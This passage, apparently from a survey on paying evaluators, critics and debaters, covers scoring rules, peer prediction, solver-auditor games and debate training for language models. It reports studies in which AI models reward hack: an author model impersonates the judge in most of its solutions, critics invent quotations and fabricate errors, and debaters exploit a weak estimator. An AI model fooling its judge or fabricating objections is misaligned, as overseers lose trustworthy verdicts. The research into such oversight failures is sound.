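Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, also score answers against one another, but with a simpler question. They ask a language model whether two answers come from the same source, such as a news article. Half of the pairs do, and the rest are shuffled. If the model recognises 90% of the real pairs and rejects 80% of the shuffled ones, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A model that can't tell the difference scores zero.

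The theory behind this is the *data processing inequality*, which implies that an evaluator that distorts what it knows can only reduce the information its report shares with other reports about the same source. Logarithmic measures obey the same inequality, but in the worst case each further unit of information takes exponentially more data to confirm. The bounded measure that Robertson and Koyejo use avoids this problem.

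The experiment used about 30 kinds of evaluator for each of ten tasks in translation, summarising and peer review. Some were faithful, some distorted the content, and some made little effort. A scoring method succeeded when it scored a pair of faithful answers higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad answer, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. GPT-4o-mini averaged 73% when asked about the source and 66% when asked which answer was better, even though it could see the original text in the second case.

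They then disguised the answers to one summarising task in four ways: changing the case of some letters, adding formatting tags, padding the text with a string of X's, or inserting short codes. The same-source question scored 71% to 76% under these attacks, down from 77%. The quality judge scored 54% to 67% with the original text and about 50% or less without it. In another task, the quality judge preferred summaries that invented a conspiracy theory to human-written ones.

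The same-source score worked better against disguise than as a measure of quality. The conspiracy summaries scored 0.62 and the human ones 0.64. On reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, its success rate fell to 54%. Low-effort AI reviews averaged 0.894, almost the same as the 0.901 for faithful AI reviews. Reviews by the conference's human reviewers averaged only 0.818, so a conference that paid by this score would have paid them less than a model that wrote generic comments.

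Robertson and Koyejo state that their score measures information shared with peers, not correctness. They didn't test an evaluator that tries to maximise the overlap, for example by repeating every detail of the source, useful or not. The data processing inequality doesn't protect against this, because such an evaluator adds shared material instead of distorting what it knows. The even-line rule above exploits the same gap.

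### Reviews with many points

Even when the principal has a trusted judgment to compare a review with, they must decide how to score the many points a review usually covers. A teacher who marks students' reviews of each other's homework may have a rubric with ten items, such as whether a proof states its base case. Li and colleagues show that the obvious method, scoring each item separately and taking the average, can leave students with almost no incentive to read the homework.

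Suppose there are n items, each equally likely to be right or wrong, and a careful reading settles each one with probability 1/n. A correct call scores 1, a wrong call 0, and "don't know" ½. Careful reading settles one item on average, and settling an item raises its expected score from ½ to 1. The incentive to read carefully is therefore an increase of only 1/(2n) in the expected average score across all items, or 0.05 with ten items.

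Instead of averaging scores across items, the payment rule can let the reviewer choose the one item on which it is scored. A careful reader settles at least one of the ten items with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, and choosing that item raises its score from ½ to 1. The incentive to read carefully is therefore about 0.33, and stays above 0.31 however many items the rubric has. If a careful reading costs 3, the maximum payment has to be 60 under averaging but only about 9 under this rule. The rule requires only the prior for each item, and Li and colleagues prove that its best version always gives at least an eighth of the strongest possible incentive.

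The rule works well when a single reading informs the reviewer about every item. If each item has to be checked separately, the reviewer will check one, name it and stop. Hartline and colleagues study this case. Suppose there are ten items, each costs 0.3 to check, and a check always settles it. Separate bonuses of 0.6 per item are enough to make checking worthwhile, and the reviewer then earns 6 for work that costs 3. If the principal instead pays a single sum only when all ten calls are right, a reviewer who guesses every call succeeds once in 1,024 times, so a payment of just over 3 is enough and almost all of the rent disappears.

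But all-or-nothing pay works badly when honest checks are often inconclusive. If each check settles its item only 80% of the time, a reviewer that checks every item settles them all just 11% of the time. The paper's *threshold rule* instead pays the full amount once the reviewer has made a set number of correct calls, halves the payment for each call short of that number, and pays nothing if any call is wrong. The reviewer can leave items blank, so it has no reason to guess. When the rubric has many items that the reviewer can usually settle, the paper adds up separate scores and keeps the total between a floor and a ceiling.

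Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of these two rules always achieves at least 1/1,091 of what the best possible rule would. Because this bound is so low, the theorem is a guide to the form of a good rule but little help in predicting how well it will perform in a given class.

### Scoring a written review

Most reviews are prose, but a scoring rule needs claims and probabilities. A model judge can grade prose directly, but a reviewer may be able to raise its grade by inventing criticisms. ElicitationGPT, a method that Yifan Wu and Jason Hartline proposed in 2024, uses the language model only to read the review, not to grade it. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works and extends it.

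The method starts from an instructor's reviews of several submissions for the same assignment. A language model breaks them into statements, pairs each statement with its opposite, and groups similar pairs into a list of points, such as "the algorithm's logic is correct / is incorrect". For each point, the model records whether each instructor review agrees, disagrees or is silent, and the share of agreement becomes the prior. The model then reads the student's review in the same way. An ordinary proper scoring rule compares the student's position on each point with the instructor's, and treats silence as a report of the prior.

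The result is still proper if the model misreads a student's position on a point less than half the time. It also assumes that students are either sure of a point or know nothing about it, which fits the reviews in the data. A student who knows nothing about a point can't raise their expected score by claiming otherwise, even if the model makes other errors in reading the text.

A proper score can still differ widely from the mark a teacher would give. Lu and colleagues therefore search among proper rules that add up a separate score for each point, and choose the one closest to the instructor's marks. They used 516 student reviews from two undergraduate algorithms classes.

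| Scoring rule | Correlation with the instructor's marks | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the instructor | 0.72 | 1.7 |
| Equal average of V-shaped scores | 0.29 | 9.5 |
| Best-informed point only | 0.21 | 18.4 |
| Same mark for everyone | – | 3.7 |

Alignment changes how much each point counts. The fitted rule for one assignment gave much more weight to whether the solution was correct than to whether it was clearly written. Every rule in the search is proper, so students lose nothing by being honest, but they gain little by investigating a point with almost no weight.

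The rule that scores only the best-informed point came last in agreement with the instructor, although it gives the strongest incentive to read when one reading informs every point. A mark based on a single point can motivate a reviewer and still describe the whole review poorly. The experiment didn't test whether students put in more work, so a teacher who cares mainly about effort can't use this table to choose a rule.

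### When reviewers have an AI report

Human reviewers can now have a language model write their reviews. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models an unpaid reviewer who can decline the invitation, read the paper, or submit an AI report as their own. The model isn't supported by field data, but invented numbers make its mechanism easy to follow.

Suppose a reviewer loses 2 in time and obligations by accepting an invitation and gains 5 in reputation from a convincing report. The effort of reading the paper varies between reviewers, spread evenly from 0 to 6. An AI report earns a fraction γ of the reputation, depending on how convincing it looks. When γ is below 0.4, an AI report earns less than the 2 lost by accepting, so no one submits one. The half of reviewers whose reading effort is below 3 accept and read, and the rest decline.

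Once γ reaches 0.4, everyone accepts the invitation to review. The same half still read the paper, but the others now submit AI reports, so a journal that invites two reviewers gets one real review on average. If γ rises to 0.8, only a sixth of reviewers read the paper, so the editor learns less even though more people agree to review. Hakobyan assumes that an AI report contains no information, which makes the loss of information look larger than it would be with a competent model.

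In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, Gans (2026) finds that even helpful AI reports can reduce what an editor learns. If both reviewers see the same report, they may repeat its errors, look into the same areas and miss the same problems. Giving it to only one of them can work better. A report that arrives after the reviews are submitted still affects reviewers' work if they know beforehand which issues it will cover.

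Reviewers who rely on the same AI report agree more often, so a journal that paid them by peer prediction would pay them more for relying on it. Gans suggests instead using disagreement as evidence about the policy on who receives the report. A journal can vary this at random and compare how much reviewers disagree under each arrangement, without knowing any paper's true quality.

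## Paying critics and debaters

A critic's job is to find faults, so the obvious payment is a bounty for each one. The table compares the bounty with a bonus, a share and a prize in the running example, where the critic either flags a program as flawed or stays silent. Under the bounty and the bonus, a trusted engineer determines whether the program is flawed. Under the share, the principal holds back flagged programs and ships the rest. Under the prize, the critic argues against the program's author before a judge.

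| Payment | Flags a flawed program | Flags a sound program | Silent on a flawed program | Silent on a sound program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 10 for a confirmed flaw | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 10 for a correct call (a proper score) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A tenth of the result | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Prize of 10 for persuading the judge | 10 if the judge agrees | 10 if the judge agrees | 0 | 0 |

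The bounty encourages false alarms, just as a bonus for recommending sound programs encourages untested approvals. A critic earns nothing for correctly staying silent. Flagging every program earns 5 on average, while testing first earns 4 before the cost of the test.

The principal can repair the bounty by charging the critic 10 for every flag the engineer rejects. Testing then earns 4 − 1 − 3 = 0, the same as flagging everything or staying silent, so the critic is just willing to test. The repaired bounty equals the bonus for a correct call minus 10 for every sound program, so it is a proper scoring rule. If nine programs in ten are sound, the same calculation gives a bounty of 50 and a charge of about 5.6, which are the kinked rule's payments for that case. If the critic can't pay charges, the principal has to add back the amount she subtracted for sound programs, and the average payment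 in the original example returns to 8.

She can also make guessing harder by paying the bounty only when the critic names the faulty module, as in the earlier example with ten modules. A blind guess then succeeds on one program in twenty. If the test identifies the right module whenever it catches a flaw, a bounty of 8.3 is enough. The critic would still name a module at random when a program passes the test, since there is no charge for a wrong guess. Charging 0.2 for each rejected report is enough to stop this.

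The four payments differ most when the project fails. If the critic misses a flaw and the program ships, the critic loses money only if it holds a share. If the critic flags the flaw and the principal ships anyway, the bounty and the bonus each pay 10, while the share costs the critic 10. A critic that helped write the program could also plant a flaw and report it, which would earn 10 under the bounty or the bonus but nothing with a share.

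The prize for persuading a judge rewards false alarms whenever the judge believes some of them, but it can still produce useful information. Suppose the critic objects to every program, and the judge upholds 60% of objections to flawed programs and 30% of objections to sound ones. A principal who ships whatever the judge clears earns 15 on average. Now suppose the critic can run the test, and the judge upholds 90% of objections backed by a real failure. Testing then raises the critic's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, so a prize of 25 covers the test's cost of 3. The critic still objects to every program, but the principal now earns 27 on average, close to the 30 that an honest report of the test would bring.

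### No bets against the project

A critic paid by bounty or bonus can profit from a project that goes badly. This is safe when an engineer checks every program and the critic can't affect its quality, but dangerous when the payment depends on the result of a decision the critic can influence.

Suppose one of several experts holds a negative 5% share, so it receives 5 when a shipped program loses 100 and owes 5 when a shipped program earns 100. If it learns that shipping would earn 60 on average, it expects to lose 3 from shipping and recommends holding. If it learns that shipping would lose 60 on average, it expects to gain 3 and recommends shipping. Both recommendations go against the principal's interests.

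Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this problem is general. In their model, each expert has private evidence, and the principal takes the best action given all of it. If honest reporting is an equilibrium, and one expert's evidence could still lead to any action and any forecast whatever the others have reported, then that expert's pay must be a proper decision scoring rule, which means a non-negative number of shares in the project. Such an expert cannot be allowed to *short-sell*, or hold a stake that gains value when the project does badly.

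An expert with bad news can still profit from reporting it. A critic that receives a tenth of the result expects to lose 6 if the principal ships a program that has failed the test, and it can avoid that loss by persuading her not to ship it.

The ban rules out an attractive feature of prediction markets, where traders earn money in proportion to how far they move the market towards the truth. Suppose an expert may learn either that shipping is worth 60, as everybody believed, or that shipping would lose 60 but a distributor will pay 60 for the program. The expert expects a result of 60 after either discovery, so its average pay must be the same, although only the second changes the decision. An expert whose evidence turns out to be useless therefore still gets paid. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest adjusting for this beforehand by giving each expert shares in proportion to what its information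 is worth to the principal on average.

The ban doesn't apply to an expert that can't change the decision. In one of their examples, the first expert sometimes knows the best action for certain, and the principal then always follows its advice. In that case, she can pay the second expert an ordinary quadratic score for forecasting the result, even if it forecasts a bad one, because it can no longer steer her towards a more predictable action.

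Debate doesn't break the rule, even though the critic wins exactly what the author loses, because a debater's pay depends on the judge's verdict, not on how the project turns out. Once the judge has ruled, the critic earns the same whether the program ships, succeeds or fails, so it has no reason to want a bad program shipped. The theorem also concerns mechanisms in which the experts report honestly and the principal believes them, whereas debate allows a critic to argue a case it doesn't believe and relies on the judge to sort good arguments from bad. The conflict would return if the judge waited to see how the shipped program performed before awarding the prize, because the critic would have a bet on the result.

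### Predictors in competition

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, also uses zero-sum competition, but to discourage predictors from steering the principal towards predictable actions. A single predictor paid for accuracy has a reason to do this, as when the critic recommended holding every program. Hudson has two or more predictors forecast the outcome of every action. Each earns its own score for the action taken, minus the average score of the others. The principal believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best.

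Suppose both predictors know that a program has passed the test, so it is 80% likely to be sound, and the principal uses the quadratic rule with a maximum of 33.3. A lone critic would prefer to recommend holding. But with two honest predictors, the scores cancel and each earns 0 whatever the principal does, so neither gains by steering her.

A predictor loses money by lying. If one predictor falsely says that the program is only 40% likely to be sound, the principal believes the other one and ships, and the liar loses 33.3 × 0.4² = 5.3 to its rival. If both say 40% and she doesn't ship, either of them could gain 5.3 by telling the truth. Exaggerating also loses money. If one predictor says that a program that failed the test is 90% likely to be sound, the principal ships it, and that predictor loses about 16.

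Hudson proves that the principal takes her preferred action in every equilibrium, and that the forecasts for that action are honest. These forecasts cover the full range of possible outcomes, while a single expert with shares would reveal only the average. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, but not wildly, because if one predictor badly misjudged an action, a rival could profit by getting the principal to try it. In a toy environment, zero-sum training improved the forecasts and the principal's results. It also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than taking away the incentive to manipulate.

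The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the same facts, so it doesn't contradict the ban on short-selling, which concerns experts with private evidence. When their knowledge differs, a predictor can profit from the principal's mistake. Suppose one predictor knows that a program has failed the test, while the other believes it is 60% likely to be sound. The principal believes the more favourable forecast and ships the program. She loses 60 on average, while the better-informed predictor wins 5.3 from its rival and so has no reason to prevent her mistake.

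The scheme also doesn't account for effort. If both predictors run the test, each earns 0 on average and loses the 3 it spent on the test. Firms would need a fixed fee to take part, but a model in training wouldn't, because it can't refuse.

Hudson objects to paying by shares because the principal must specify how much she values each outcome, which is hard in general. An outcome might also change her values or prevent her from reporting them honestly. However, a share requires her to value only the outcome that occurs. Under the zero-sum scheme, she has to compare forecasts of what each action might lead to, and predictors may learn to propose actions whose forecasts merely look good to her.

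The principal can also get both a recommendation and a full forecast by splitting the job between two predictors. One recommends an action and receives a share of the result. The other forecasts the result of that action and is paid by a proper scoring rule. Neither interferes with the other, and they can have different information. This uses Oesterheld and Conitzer's exception, since the forecaster reports only after the decision is settled. The zero-sum scheme still has an advantage if the principal cares about the distribution of results and not only the average.

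### When the solver reacts to the auditor

So far, half of the programs have been flawed regardless of what the principal paid the critic. But if another AI system writes the programs, its error rate may depend on how often somebody checks them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a *solver*, which answers questions, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to have an answer checked. In the simplest version, a check always reveals the truth.

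Let p be the probability that the solver gives a good answer and q the probability that the auditor checks it. The solver receives r_A for a good answer or an unchecked one, and r_M if a check exposes a bad one. It also gains Ω from giving a bad answer, because training may have taught it that a convincing guess pays better than admitting doubt. A good answer therefore earns r_A, and a bad one earns

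q × r_M + (1 − q) × r_A + Ω.

The two are equal when

q = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The auditor pays a cost k for each check. It earns a bounty B if the answer is bad and pays a charge F if the answer is good. A check therefore brings it (1 − p)B − pF − k on average, and not checking brings 0. These are equal when

p = (B − k) / (B + F).

If q were higher than the first formula gives, the solver would stop making errors, and the auditor would have nothing to find. If q were lower, the solver would always err, and the auditor would check everything. So when Ω is positive but smaller than the gap r_A − r_M, and the bounty exceeds the cost of a check, the only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning each side randomises at the rate that leaves the other indifferent.

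The solver's payments affect only how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's payments affect only how often the solver gives good answers. A heavier penalty for the solver therefore makes the auditor check less and leaves the error rate unchanged.

Suppose the solver earns 10 for a good or unchecked answer, loses 10 for a caught error, and gains an extra 4 from a convincing bad answer. The auditor pays 3 for each check, earns 27 for a catch, and loses another 3 if the answer was good. Then q = 4/20 = 20% and p = 24/30 = 80%.

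| | Bad answers | Answers checked | Bad answers that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Solver's penalty raised from 10 to 30 | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Auditor's bounty raised from 27 to 57 | 10% | 20% | 8% |

The heavier penalty leaves the principal worse off because more bad answers go undetected. The larger bounty halves the errors. Under the old bounty, the auditor would have lost 3 per check at an error rate of 10%, so it would have stopped checking and errors would have risen again.

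Mistakes in the check limit what the bounty can achieve. Suppose the check wrongly condemns 10% of good answers. Once the bounty exceeds 57, the auditor profits from checking even when every answer is good, because the bounties it collects for false condemnations cover its costs. It then checks everything, which is expensive.

The result, which Agarwal and colleagues don't claim as new, is known in the theory of inspections and law enforcement as the "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments with people, heavier punishment reduced inspections, but offenders also responded to it more than the equilibrium predicts. The equilibrium may also be unstable when both sides learn gradually, so the formulas show the direction of the incentives but don't predict what two trained models will do.

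### Training a solver and an auditor

The Princeton team therefore varies the rewards during training. Both the solver and the auditor are copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming. The solver writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor then writes one test that it expects the program to fail, or abstains. Existing tests for each problem show whether the program was correct.

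The team first set the value of each outcome to the principal: 1 for a correct program that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for an abstention by the solver, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught error. A controller then chose among eight sets of rewards for the two models. After each round of training, it measured the principal's average value on separate problems. It favoured the sets that had recently done well but still tried the others.

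The comparison covered three alternatives: training both models with rewards of 1 or 0, using the controller's default set throughout, and training the solver alone for the same total number of steps. The *hallucination rate* is the share of all samples in which the solver submitted an incorrect program.

| Training | Hallucination rate on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 |
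| Solver alone | 0.622 |
| Both models, rewards of 1 or 0 | 0.608 |
| Both models, default rewards | 0.598 |
| Both models, changing rewards | 0.286 |

The changing rewards cut the rate by 52% compared with the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest tasks, the rate was 32% lower than for the version trained with rewards of 1 or 0 (0.5675 against 0.84).

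Much of the improvement came from abstaining. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems than the one trained with rewards of 1 or 0, and it did worse than the original model by the team's own measure of value. But it was good at choosing when to abstain. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, 99% of its programs failed, compared with 85% across all the problems.

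When a solver was trained without an auditor and received a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained much more often, declining 97.5% of the held-out problems and every problem in LiveCodeBench.

The default rewards failed in a way consistent with the model of the game. As the solver improved, the auditor stopped checking, and midway through training it abstained 99.7% of the time. The auditor received no penalty for abstaining on a faulty program, but it lost 0.15 for a test that missed the fault and 2 for an invalid test, so abstaining was the safe choice once most programs were correct.

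A possible remedy is to send a judge every flagged answer and a random selection of the unflagged ones. If the judge reviews 10% of unflagged answers and the auditor loses 30 for each miss the judge finds, the auditor loses 3 on average for each bad answer it doesn't flag. Agarwal and colleagues propose this for work without ready-made tests.

The experiment is weak evidence that any particular reward is right. Each result comes from a single training run. By the end, the controller's estimates for its eight sets of rewards were all between 0.260 and 0.278, so none was clearly best. Two of the sets also rewarded the solver more for abstaining than any of the alternatives did, which may explain part of the difference.

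### Debate before a judge

When there are no ready-made tests, someone has to decide whether the critic is right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems in a zero-sum debate, in which two debaters try to convince a judge and one wins what the other loses. The judge may know less than either debater, but each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and his colleagues ran early experiments in which debaters helped a limited judge classify an image by pointing out details in it.

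A debater might still win with a persuasive argument that is too hard for the judge to evaluate. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover–estimator debate* to reduce this risk. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on this protocol, using long-text questions with verifiable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory, but the models did not learn to reason truthfully. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that training by small updates doesn't reliably lead to the equilibrium the rewards are meant to produce.

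Other researchers have asked whether a critic helps a weak judge at all, leaving aside training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solves a problem, a second copy of it agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called *consultancy*, the first model defends its solution without a critic.

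*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), by the same team, added mathematics problems. The first four columns of figures below give the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights its performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last column gives the judge's gain in accuracy with debate compared with consultancy, in percentage points.

| Task, debater and judge | Debate | One critique, no rebuttals | Consultancy | Solution alone | Accuracy gain |
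|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 | 10.8 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 10.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 2.5 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 | 5.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 | 7.6 |
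| Code, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 1.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.6 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight cases; the accuracy gains in the other three (1.5, 1.3 and 0.6) could be due to chance. Debate helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. A single critique did about as well as a full debate, so a principal who only wants a better verdict can skip the rebuttals.

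The baseline, a one-sided defence, calls for some caution because in mathematics the judges did worse with it than with the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone as with a debate, so there the critic only undid the harm of the defence. The measured gain from debate also depends on the metric. For the larger Qwen models in mathematics, debate raised macro-F1 by about 15 points but accuracy by only 2.5.

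According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Even the judges that benefited often just followed the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. If a prize depended on such a judge, a critic could often win it by raising false alarms.

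The critics in these tests earned no reward and could agree with the solution, and one reader objected that this is closer to an assisted grader than to a debate. Elasky and colleagues accept the point and outline a reward for training. When the two models disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and neither gains or loses if they are right. If every gain and loss is 1 and the verdict is always right, a critic does better by agreeing only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the solution is correct. This reward still biases the critic towards objecting, because agreeing never earns anything.

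### Training debaters

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used the prize to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both the author of a solution and its critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution by voting eight times. The author's reward was the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest, so six votes for the author gave 0.75 to the author and 0.25 to the critic.

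Without a critic, the author learned to fool the judge, a failure called *reward hacking*, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
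| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using known answers. The gain was only 2 percentage points, but accuracy also held up as training continued. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic behaved as its payment would suggest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, whichever instructions it had received. It sometimes pointed out steps the author had skipped and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the author of misreading the question. A rebuttal from the author helped in that case,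 although it had made no difference with the stronger judge.

The author can improve even when the critic is dishonest. In one experiment with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead it. The critic kept fabricating errors, but the author stopped following its instructions, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate. The author improved because correct solutions still won more often than wrong ones, as in the example with the prize of 25.

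That advantage is fragile. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because their length swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. They cite a similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, in which the author's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

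No published study appears to compare shares and scoring rules directly as payment for AI critics. The nearest evidence is a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who trained a critic on fixed solutions with known answers. One version rewarded the critic for classifying each solution correctly. The other rewarded it when the judge reached the right verdict, which resembles a share because the critic gains only if the decision turns out well. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The team suspects that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy. A share may therefore give a critic the right goal but still be a poor training signal when the critic can identify the right answer and the decision-maker doesn't respond to its arguments.
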